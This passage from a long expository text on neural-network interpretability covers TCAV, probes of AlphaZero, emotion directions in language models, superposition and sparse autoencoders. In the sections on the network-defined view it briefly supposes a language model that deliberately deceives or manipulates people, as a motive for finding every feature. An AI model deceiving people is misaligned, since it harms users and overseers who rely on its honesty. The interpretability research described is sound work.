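Nobody knew for certain what the network relied on in any of these cases. To get closer to a known answer, Kim and colleagues built a training set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written into each picture. The noise level $p$ was the chance that a random word, such as "rabbit", would replace the correct caption. At $p = 0$, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab", so a network could learn to recognise the cab, the word or both. At $p = 1$, every caption was random and therefore useless for recognising the object.

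The researchers trained four networks, each at a different noise level, and tested them on pictures without captions. A network's accuracy should stay high if it had relied on the picture and fall if it had relied on the caption. This gave an approximate ground truth that didn't depend on CAVs. For the TCAV scores, they built an image concept from each class's pictures and a caption concept from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

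For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the picture and sometimes on the caption, and both measures rose with the noise level.

The cucumber result is the more convincing of the two. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can recognise the class from the picture alone, but not that the picture matters more than the caption. Suppose the cab logit is $i + c$, where $i$ is 1 if the picture shows a cab, $c$ is 1 if the caption reads "cab", and the network answers "cab" whenever the logit is above 0.5. Without captions it would still recognise every cab, even though the two cues count equally. With perfect CAVs, both concepts would get a TCAV score of 1. For some of the cucumber networks, accuracy fell without captions, which is harder to explain unless those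 networks relied on the captions.

This experiment is the best evidence in the paper that TCAV scores track what a network uses, because the scores could have failed to match an independent measurement. The test is fairly easy, though, since a printed word and a photograph of a cucumber have little in common, which makes their CAVs much easier to separate than those for *striped* and *dotted*.

### What people learned from saliency maps

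Kim and colleagues next asked whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and used the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two types of saliency map. For each task, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

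Using the maps, the workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or chose the wrong one. For the cab network trained with perfect captions, they rated the caption as more important, although the network did well without it. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

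None of the workers saw any TCAV results, so the study is evidence that these two types of map failed at this task, but not that TCAV scores help people understand a network better. The study also used accuracy without captions to determine which concept was "more important", so the weakness of that measure also affects the cab results.

### Diabetic eye disease

The medical test used a model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors assign grades by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues tested whether the model was sensitive to the same signs and discussed the results with a medical expert.

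At level 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors use and low for one that they don't. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should. A sign that the paper abbreviates as HMA also scored relatively high, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade and it appears more often at level 2. The model was already known to grade many level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

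A result that contradicts the user's expectations and fits a known fault is more informative than another case like stripes and zebras. But this result fits the fault only loosely. A high score at level 1 means that a small step towards HMA usually raises the *level 1* logit, whereas the known error was to answer "level 2" too often. The score doesn't show whether the same step raises the level 2 logit by more. The result is consistent with a model that has trouble separating the two levels, but it doesn't show that HMA caused the mistakes.

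### From photographs to chess

Researchers continued to use TCAV after moving on from the networks on which Kim and colleagues tested it. Wenkmann and Garreau describe later versions for video, for explaining single predictions, and for concepts whose examples can't be separated by a flat boundary. Their own experiments cover images, tables, text and combinations of these. Wenkmann and Garreau also show that the random variation in a CAV shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, but other researchers have found kinds of instability that extra random examples don't remove.

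The image classifiers had all learned from photographs that people had sorted into classes, so they may have represented human concepts only because people had supplied the labels. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested this possibility on DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaZero's network, combined with a search through possible moves, played at a superhuman level. Kim and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik were among the paper's co-authors.

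McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to every chess position. For example, one function is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with explicit formulas for properties such as king safety, piece mobility and the overall value of a position. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, such as forks and pins. A function defines a concept much less ambiguously than a set of pictures does, and a computer can apply it to any number of positions. The researchers took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and used at least 50,000 training positions for each concept.

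For each concept and layer, they trained a *probe*, a simple model that reads a concept from activations. With activations $z_n$ and concept values $c_n$, the probe for a concept with a continuous range of values minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (w\cdot z_n + b - c_n)^2 + \lambda\big(\|w\|_1 + |b|\big).$$

The last term penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, so that the probe can use only a small part of the layer's 16,384 activations. This makes it less likely that the probe learns the concept by itself instead of reading it from the network. McGrath and colleagues scored these probes on new positions by

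$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2},$$

where $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

They also trained probes on the raw board to see what the network's calculations added. To check that a probe couldn't fit just anything, they trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

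Early in training, the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation did very badly. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps, the probe reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers of the network, meaning that its squared errors were less than a quarter of those from always guessing the average. It became steadily easier to predict from deeper layers whether the opponent threatened checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. A second training run gave very similar results. These findings show that a network can develop something close to human concepts without human labels.

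Some concepts didn't fit this pattern. Probes for several concepts involving pawns did poorly at every layer, perhaps because there are many pawns and the penalty on weights makes it hard to account for them all. Threats and material imbalance were easiest to read in early layers and became much harder to read in later ones, so a researcher who looked only at the last layer would miss them.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe of AlphaZero's network was most wrong in predicting Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish resolves such exchanges through search, while AlphaZero's network may have to anticipate them. The probe apparently picked up AlphaZero's own way of valuing a position, which is similar to Stockfish's but not the same.

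The researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the concept values to see how the concepts related to the network's output. Material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000. Kramnik, who hadn't yet seen these results, studied games between versions of the program from different stages of training. He found that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, and that the version at 64,000 steps differed from the one at 32,000 mainly in its understanding of king safety. His judgement supports the order in which the concepts appeared.

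Probing measures correlation, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the internal representations that the probes found. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a probe may have found something that merely accompanies the concept and that no value of $r^2$ marks the point where a concept is definitely present. Finding chess knowledge that people lack requires a different method, which *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tried out with four grandmasters.

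### Directions from labelled text

Language models process text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token. Researchers can therefore build concept directions from texts much as Kim and colleagues built them from pictures. They often subtract the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

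*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested directions for 500 concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2, using 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The test set also contained misleading examples, which used a related word in a different sense. On a measure of how well the directions separated the texts, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, the difference between averages scored 0.942 and a linear classifier scored 0.940. A classifier that only counted words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914, so most of this success can be achieved with vocabulary alone.

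Wu and colleagues also tried *steering*, in which they added a direction to the model's activations while it wrote. Another language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The average overall score was 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt and 0.239 for steering with the difference between averages. The linear classifier's direction, which is the closest to a CAV, scored 0.098, so a direction that is good at detecting a concept can be poor at producing it.

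Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied one family of concepts in more detail in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for each of 171 emotion words on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations across its stories, starting from the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average over all emotions to get the emotion's direction, so the direction for "sad" separates sadness from other emotions rather than from the absence of emotion. Finally, they removed the main patterns of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral texts.

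The directions responded to appropriate passages in documents unrelated to the stories. They also responded to differences in meaning. In one test, a user reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, said that the pain was gone and asked for more. In later layers, activation along the "terrified" direction was higher for the dangerous 8,000-milligram dose. Word counts couldn't easily explain this result, since the two messages differ by a single digit.

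Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the directions affected the model's choices. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and used its choices to rate each activity. Then they steered the model with each of 35 emotion directions while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Directions whose activation correlated with higher ratings before steering also tended to raise ratings when added ($r = 0.85$). Unlike TCAV, this experiment made a large change to the model's activations and measured the effect. This is stronger evidence that the directions influence the model's choices, although steering might have worked by making an activity itself seem hostile.

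The same study suggests that high held-out accuracy, the check that Kim and colleagues used for CAVs, doesn't guarantee that a probe detects the intended concept. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to recognise a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker hid it. On held-out dialogues about hidden emotions, it picked the right emotion out of 15 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content. The held-out dialogues came from the same source as the training dialogues, so they probably shared the same accidental patterns.

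Replications in other models have reproduced part of the emotion results. In Claude, the direction along which the 171 emotions varied most correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is ($r = 0.81$). *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the same procedure with Gemma 2 27B and found a correlation of 0.72. But the correlation was already 0.48 in the model's fixed token vectors, before it had processed any context, so some of the structure comes from the meanings of individual words. Hollowell didn't repeat the steering experiments.

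van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, on stories written by each of them. The correlation with pleasantness peaked at 0.76 and 0.83. For arousal, or the intensity of an emotion, the result depended mostly on the stories. With those written by Apertus, the highest correlations with human ratings were 0.17 and 0.21, and with those written by Gemma they were 0.45 and 0.41. Changing the author of the examples made far more difference than changing the model under study.

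## The view that the network defines the feature

The experiments with CAVs and probes began with lists of concepts that people had written, so they could miss a property that nobody thought to list. A longer list would help only a little because, as *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* points out, people could ask about an unlimited number of concepts.

The alternative is to start with the network's activations and work out what they consist of. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue for this approach because they would like to be confident that a language model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing for known concepts can show that some of them are present, but ruling out every dangerous one would take a list of all the network's features.

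A more modest reason for this view is that a CAV may reflect the analyst's choice of examples more than the network, since one can be computed even from unrelated photographs. A direction found by decomposing activations must at least account for some of them.

### Three working definitions

Elhage and colleagues wanted a word for the properties that researchers had seen neurons respond to, such as curves. They considered three definitions and said it was probably too early to commit to one.

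The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Let $a$ be 1 if a photograph contains a cat and 0 otherwise, and define $b$ the same way for cars. Then $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$ all count as features. Elhage and colleagues found this too broad because *cat* and *car* look like features, while cat plus car looks like a mixture of two. The features they had in mind also seemed to be basic abstractions that form reliably across models, which isn't true of arbitrary functions.

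The mixtures $a+b$ and $a-b$ together contain the same information as $a$ and $b$ (half their sum is $a$, for example), so it is not obvious what is wrong with them. One difference is that the mixtures are zero less often. Suppose 1% of photographs contain a cat and 1%, independently, contain a car. A photograph with only a cat has one non-zero value when described by $a$ and $b$, but two when described by the mixtures. Over many photographs, the mixtures produce almost twice as many non-zero values. Sparse autoencoders rely on a preference for descriptions with few non-zero values.

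Under the second definition, a feature is a property that people can understand. All the features that prompted the discussion fit this definition, but Elhage and colleagues rejected it because of cases like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold. AlphaFold might discover an important chemical structure that people don't initially understand. By this definition, the structure would become a feature only once people understood it, even though nothing in AlphaFold had changed.

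The paper's working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors appear in many advanced vision networks, so *curve* is a feature. A property that shares a neuron with others in today's networks also counts if a larger network would give it a neuron of its own. The definition relies on agreement between networks rather than on whether people can understand the property.

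Elhage and colleagues call this definition slightly circular. The circularity comes from "sufficiently large", because the obvious test of whether a network is large enough is whether it has a neuron for every feature. The definition is also hard to apply, since the network it refers to may not exist. Their paper leaves open whether larger networks would stop sharing neurons between features.

### Five features in two dimensions

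Some neurons seem to respond to only one property, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers therefore can't list a network's features just by going through its neurons. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Another neuron, in a classic vision model, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

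*Superposition* is one explanation. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A network could therefore store more features than it has neurons, though the features would interfere somewhat with one another.

Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training tiny networks on artificial data. In their simplest example, the input $x$ is a list of five features of differing importance. Each is 0 with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the five numbers into two and then recover them:

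$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the two-dimensional space. Training minimises the squared errors, with larger weights on the more important features.

| Sparsity | What the trained network stores |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
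| 80% | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | All five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon |

Suppose features 1 and 2 have the opposite directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If feature 1 has the value 0.8 and the others are absent, then $h$ is (0.8, 0). The readings for features 1 and 2 are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU changes the second to 0, so both are correct. If both features have the value 0.8, they cancel and the network loses them. At 80% sparsity, both features are present in only 4% of inputs, so the loss is worth accepting, but at 0% sparsity it would happen every time.

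In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. When feature 1 has the value 1, its two neighbours each get a reading of about 0.31, which ReLU doesn't remove. A negative number in $b$ can cancel this, but it also lowers the reading for feature 1. Longer directions only partly make up for that. The arrangement is worthwhile because at 90% sparsity about 92% of inputs contain at most one of the five features.

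The two neurons in this example are the horizontal and vertical axes. Five directions can't line up with two axes, so at least one neuron must respond to several features. Studying that neuron more closely won't separate them, so researchers began to search for directions instead. In some parts of a network, there was never much reason to study single neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply a random invertible linear transformation to a language model's word vectors and undo it in the next set of weights without changing the model's behavior. The individual entries of those vectors therefore have no special meaning.

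Superposition can also mislead people who start with their own concepts. If unrelated features have slightly overlapping directions, an input that doesn't involve deception can still produce activations like those of known examples of deception. The same error can affect the cosine similarities that Kim and colleagues used to rank pictures.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt about what happens in the toy networks. But Elhage and colleagues put the features into the data themselves, so the experiment shows how a network could store more features than it has neurons, not that a real network's activations consist of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for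 every feature.

### Finding features before naming them

An early method that reversed the usual order of work came from Kim and three colleagues. ACE, which *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* introduced in 2019, takes about 50 pictures of one class and finds the concepts by itself. It has three steps:

1. A simple algorithm cuts each picture into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
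2. The program enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, runs it through the network, and groups segments whose activations are close together. It discards segments that fit poorly into their group.
3. Each group serves as the example set for a TCAV score.

ACE scores the groups before anyone has to name them. When the researchers applied it to Inception V3, the most important group for "basketball" showed players' jerseys, not the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they looked at. A person choosing concepts for a basketball classifier might well have tested *ball*, *hoop* and *court* and missed the jerseys.

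Thirty people then looked at sets of six segments, each with one segment from a different group. They picked out the odd one 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less when asked to describe a group in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". So people can easily recognise a group even when it's unclear which of several nested concepts it represents.

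ACE's concepts depend on its segmentation algorithm as well as the network. The algorithm determines the candidate concepts, so a property of the whole scene, such as *rainy*, is hard to find. ACE also analyzes only one class at a time.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a layer's activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, need neither segments nor classes. An SAE has two parts:

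$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $z_i$ is the amount of direction $i$ in the activations. There are several times as many entries in $z$ as in $h$. Training on activations from a large collection of inputs minimises the average of

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

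The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the use of many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Counting the non-zero entries would match the second term's goal better, but small changes to the weights almost never change the count, so it can't guide training. The second term therefore sums the amounts instead. The SAE could reduce this sum without using fewer directions, by making every $z_i$ tiny and every direction very long, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Penalising the sum also pushes the amounts below their proper values. One popular alternative avoids this by keeping only the $k$ largest entries and setting the rest to zero.

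Anthropic used this method to break down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language, Hebrew text or nutrition statements. A person who scored features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret.

Researchers usually have language models name the features because there are thousands of features to name. A model writes a short description of each feature based on the passages where it is most active. Researchers then score the description by how well another model can use it to predict the feature's activity on various texts. Anthropic's features did better than neurons on this test too.

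Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use a stricter test. A language model reads the description and writes prompts that should activate the feature and others that are close in meaning but shouldn't. If $A$ is the share of the first set that activates the feature and $B$ the share of the second set that doesn't, the score is $2AB/(A+B)$. A vague description might get $A=0.9$ and $B=0.5$, for a score of 0.64. Their program revises descriptions that fail, for up to ten rounds. On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, its descriptions scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for those from an earlier program.

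These scores measure whether a description fits a direction, not whether the network uses that direction. Some SAEs with parts frozen at random values perform about as well as fully trained ones on certain tests.

### How many features does a network have?

A person has to choose the size of the dictionary before an SAE can learn it. Anthropic calls this choice a "knob" that adjusts the resolution, with a larger dictionary giving a more detailed view. In a larger dictionary, one feature may split into several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a "bank" feature that splits into investment banks and river banks, which would be an improvement. It could also split into features that merely detect the word.

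Splitting is awkward for the view that the network defines its features, because the network stays the same while the features change. A small example shows how there can be several right answers about which features a network has. Suppose a network has to tell apart blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and we have 20 pictures to study it with. One layer has two activations. The first is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is 1 for eggs and −1 for cubes, so a blue egg is at (1, 1) and a red cube at (−1, −1).

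The natural description has two features, colour and shape. We could also describe four features, one for each kind of object, with directions that point to the four corners, or 20 features, one for each picture. All three descriptions account for what the network does with these pictures.

An SAE can't subtract a direction, so it needs four entries to describe colour and shape, one each for blue, red, egg and cube.

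| Description | Dictionary entries | Entries in use per picture | Sum of amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Kinds of object | 4 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Single pictures | 20 | 1 | about 1.41 |

For a blue egg, the first description adds one unit of (1, 0) to one unit of (0, 1). The second uses 1.41 units of (0.71, 0.71). Both rebuild the activations perfectly with four entries, but the second has the lower penalty, so training favours it. If the pictures also differed in small ways that shifted the activations a little, such as a furry or slightly translucent surface, four entries would leave small errors that 20 entries would remove. Training would then tend to push an SAE with enough entries towards memorising the pictures.

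For the same reason, an SAE trained on photographs in which cats and cars often appear together would benefit from an entry for cat plus car, the mixture that Elhage and colleagues didn't want to call a feature. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with more properties. A dictionary needs 30 entries to represent ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes separately, but 1,000 to have one for each combination.

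The descriptions stop being equivalent when we change an activation. If we change a red egg's first activation from −1 to 1, the colour-and-shape description predicts that the network will treat it as a blue egg. The description by kinds can express this change only by replacing one feature with another. The list of pictures helps little unless the altered egg closely matches one of the 20. If the next layer uses colour and shape separately, the colour-and-shape description is the best guide to unfamiliar objects.

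The other descriptions are still useful. Programmers often group inputs that their software should handle in the same way, then test each group. If a network treats all red cubes in the same way, the description by kinds reduces a huge number of possible tests to four. Even a list of single items may be the right description for facts that a network has memorised, such as celebrities' birthdays.

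*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* defends this kind of pluralism in general. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without supposing that only one of these levels is real, and the paper argues that researchers should likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. This is a reasonable answer to feature splitting, but it weakens the view that the network defines the feature, because the network determines which descriptions work while people choose among them according to their purpose. The features found also depend partly on chance, since SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can find substantially different ones.

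### Doubts about a complete list

A complete list of features would fully describe a network only if the network consisted entirely of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent *some* concepts as directions from the strong claim that they represent *all* concepts that way. It finds good support for the weak claim and substantial evidence against the strong one, including representations that lie along curves. Researchers have found many directions with a clear meaning, but they were looking for such directions, so we can infer little about the rest of the network from their success.

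Ordinary concepts don't divide into obvious units. *Dog* could be one feature or a collection of features for breeds, and *greyhound* could be a separate feature or a variation on *dog*. If we don't expect everything in a human or insect brain to correspond to a simple concept, it's unclear why we should expect it of an artificial network.

Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter to track the repetitions. The counter isn't a property of the program's input or output, and someone who looked only at which inputs made it large probably couldn't tell what it does. If a network contains something similar, an SAE might find the right direction, but the usual method of naming it from the inputs that activate it would still fail.

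The most serious doubt is that a system can contain knowledge without representing it anywhere. AlphaZero may choose one chess move over another because a long search through continuations favoured it. Some part of the system has to register the choice, but no single part has to represent the reason for it. The rule for how a knight moves could similarly be spread over many small calculations, none of which represents the rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions a related argument, that features may emerge from underlying circuits instead of existing as explicit objects.

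How much these doubts matter depends on what researchers want from a list of features. A list can help them find examples of worrying behaviour as long as networks represent many important things explicitly, and there is plenty of evidence that they do. But even a perfect list of directions couldn't guarantee that a model will never deceive anyone if deception could arise from calculations that no direction represents.

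### Features described by their effects

Researchers usually name an SAE feature after whatever activates it. But a feature also affects the output, and that effect may not match what activates it. For 215 features of Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues compared a description of what activates each feature with a description of the words it makes more likely. The two descriptions had the same core meaning for only 29.3% of the features. One of the matching features responded to construction materials and made words like "mortar" and "limestone" more likely.

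In another 63.7%, the meanings were different but related. For example, a feature that responded to tourism promoted the names of destinations, including Malibu and Puglia. In the remaining 7%, the researchers found no connection. One of these features responded to "progress" and related words but promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The mismatch is less dramatic than it sounds. A language model predicts the next word, so a feature that detects tourism should promote something other than the word "tourism". Some of the pairs that Liu and colleagues count as different are also very close, such as legal citations and the words "enacted" and "statutes". Still, one of their features responds to the word "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting", which a person who knew only what the feature responds to wouldn't guess.

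Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the balance changes with depth. They converted each feature's direction straight into word scores and listed the 20 highest-scoring words. The *input score* is the share of the feature's strongest triggers that are on this list. The *output score* measures how far the listed words rise in the model's predictions when the researchers amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

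In the first half of the model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored highly on both. A feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair.

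An input score of 0 means that the words that activate the hair feature aren't the words it promotes. Something in the input still activates it. It could respond to any text that is likely to lead to a mention of hair, which is a property of the input, though "about to mention hair" is a simpler description. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, so neither their triggers nor their effects are easy to express as a list of words.

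*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *value-like* features, which carry fixed information such as the country a city is in, from *pointer-like* features, which help carry out an operation on whatever the prompt contains. Even a description of a pointer-like feature's effect may not name any particular words. For example, if a random sequence of words occurs twice in a prompt, the model can predict the next word in the second occurrence by finding the current word in the first and copying whatever word followed it.

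To find pointer-like features, the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B four kinds of task, including copying, translation and completing rules about invented words ("Every storpist is a stopin"). They selected features that were active in at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the words. Removing all the features selected for a task always reduced accuracy more than removing equally active features chosen at random. In one task, the model had to find the label that the prompt had assigned to certain words. Removing nine features cut accuracy on this task from 100% to 18.4%, while the random removals left it at 93.6% on average.

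They then removed each feature on its own in many different prompts and recorded how every word's logit changed. If a feature always promoted the same words, these changes would point in roughly the same direction each time. They did so for only 3 of the 239 selections. The researchers counted each combination of task and SAE separately, so some features appear more than once. This result makes sense for copying, since a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits. Value-like features had more orderly effects, but only 25 of the 10,632 that the researchers could assess had a single consistent direction.

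These numbers come from one layer of a small model, on artificial prompts. The experiments also removed features in sets when measuring accuracy, so they don't establish that each one was necessary. But they give good reason to doubt that the best description of a feature is always a property of the input. Every feature is a function of the input in the broadest sense that Elhage and colleagues considered, because the network computes its activations only from the input. Describing a copying feature as "the prompt contains an earlier match for the latest words" is accurate but leaves out that the feature helps to fetch the word that followed the earlier match.

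## The view that networks have concepts people lack

Researchers who find a feature before naming it still choose the name from existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that those words aren't enough, because humans and machines have different concepts. Kim also led the work on TCAV. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that TCAV can't look for concepts that people lack, because someone has to supply examples of each concept.

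Hewitt and colleagues picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping regions, and they are most interested in the machine concepts that lie outside the overlap. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised expert players, and the program went on to win the game. It may have recognised a pattern on the board that people had never thought of, though nobody has yet worked out what the pattern was.

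Hewitt and colleagues expect machine concepts to differ from human ones even where the two seem to overlap. Researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Such a familiar name makes people more likely to see what they hoped to find, so Hewitt and colleagues would write the neuron's concept as *sentiment* with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has examined.

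### Words for machine concepts

Their remedy is the *neologism*, a new word for a human concept that a model should learn or a machine concept that people should learn. A language model turns each word of its input into a list of numbers, the word's *embedding*. The researchers add a word to the vocabulary, give it an embedding $E_w$, and write prompts that contain it. Each prompt $x$ comes with a response to encourage, $y_c$, and a response to discourage, $y_r$. Training then solves

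$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, y_c, y_r)\big],$$

where the penalty $L$ falls as the model comes to favour $y_c$ over $y_r$. Only the embedding changes, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

The "length" word replaced *ensure* in instructions to keep a response between 400 and 600 words, or between 600 and 1,000. On the test prompts, Google's Gemma model never met these limits with *ensure*, but met them much more often with the new word.

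For the "diversity" word, the researchers had a stronger model answer the same question several times, each time asking for something different from its earlier answers. They encouraged the latest answer and discouraged the one before it. They then asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 guesses 69% of the time, and within 40 more than 99% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number in 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied and raised this chance considerably.

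Both words convey a human concept to the model, so neither shows that the model has concepts people lack. A third word was meant to do the reverse, by standing for what Gemma counts as "good". Gemma scored several of its own responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When the word was used to ask for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused, saying that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. On average, it scored its "extremely good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good" ones 3.2. The refusal is informative because refusals were often the responses Gemma scored lowest, but anyone could have learned that by reading the scores.

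A successful word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while *thing* applies so widely that it conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues compare a complete account of a network's calculations to the word for the chairs, and a general remark, such as that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position, to *thing*. A new word should also refer to something just beyond what its learners already understand, so that they can learn it with help.

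Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple properties of responses, including flattery, wrong answers and brevity. On average, each new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual responses and the training examples, although the word for long responses closed only 36%. They also prompted the model to describe the new words, then put the descriptions into prompts in place of the words. Summaries of these descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, so the model's English descriptions often captured what a word did.

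Some of the model's synonyms were odd, such as "lack" for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking the same model for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. However, "lack" refers here to brevity, which people already understand, so only the name is unfamiliar.

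Another of their words comes closer to naming a concept people lack. It stands for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference response. People can define this property in a sentence, but they can't recognise it by reading a response. After training, the smaller model produced such a response 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

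### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

The position paper starts from the premise that human and machine concepts differ. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to see made a classifier label an image of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these changes alter patterns that really predict the class but that people don't notice, whereas researchers had tended to treat such mistakes as bugs.

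They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to each input, which is the broadest of the definitions that Elhage and colleagues considered. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is *useful* if

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho$$

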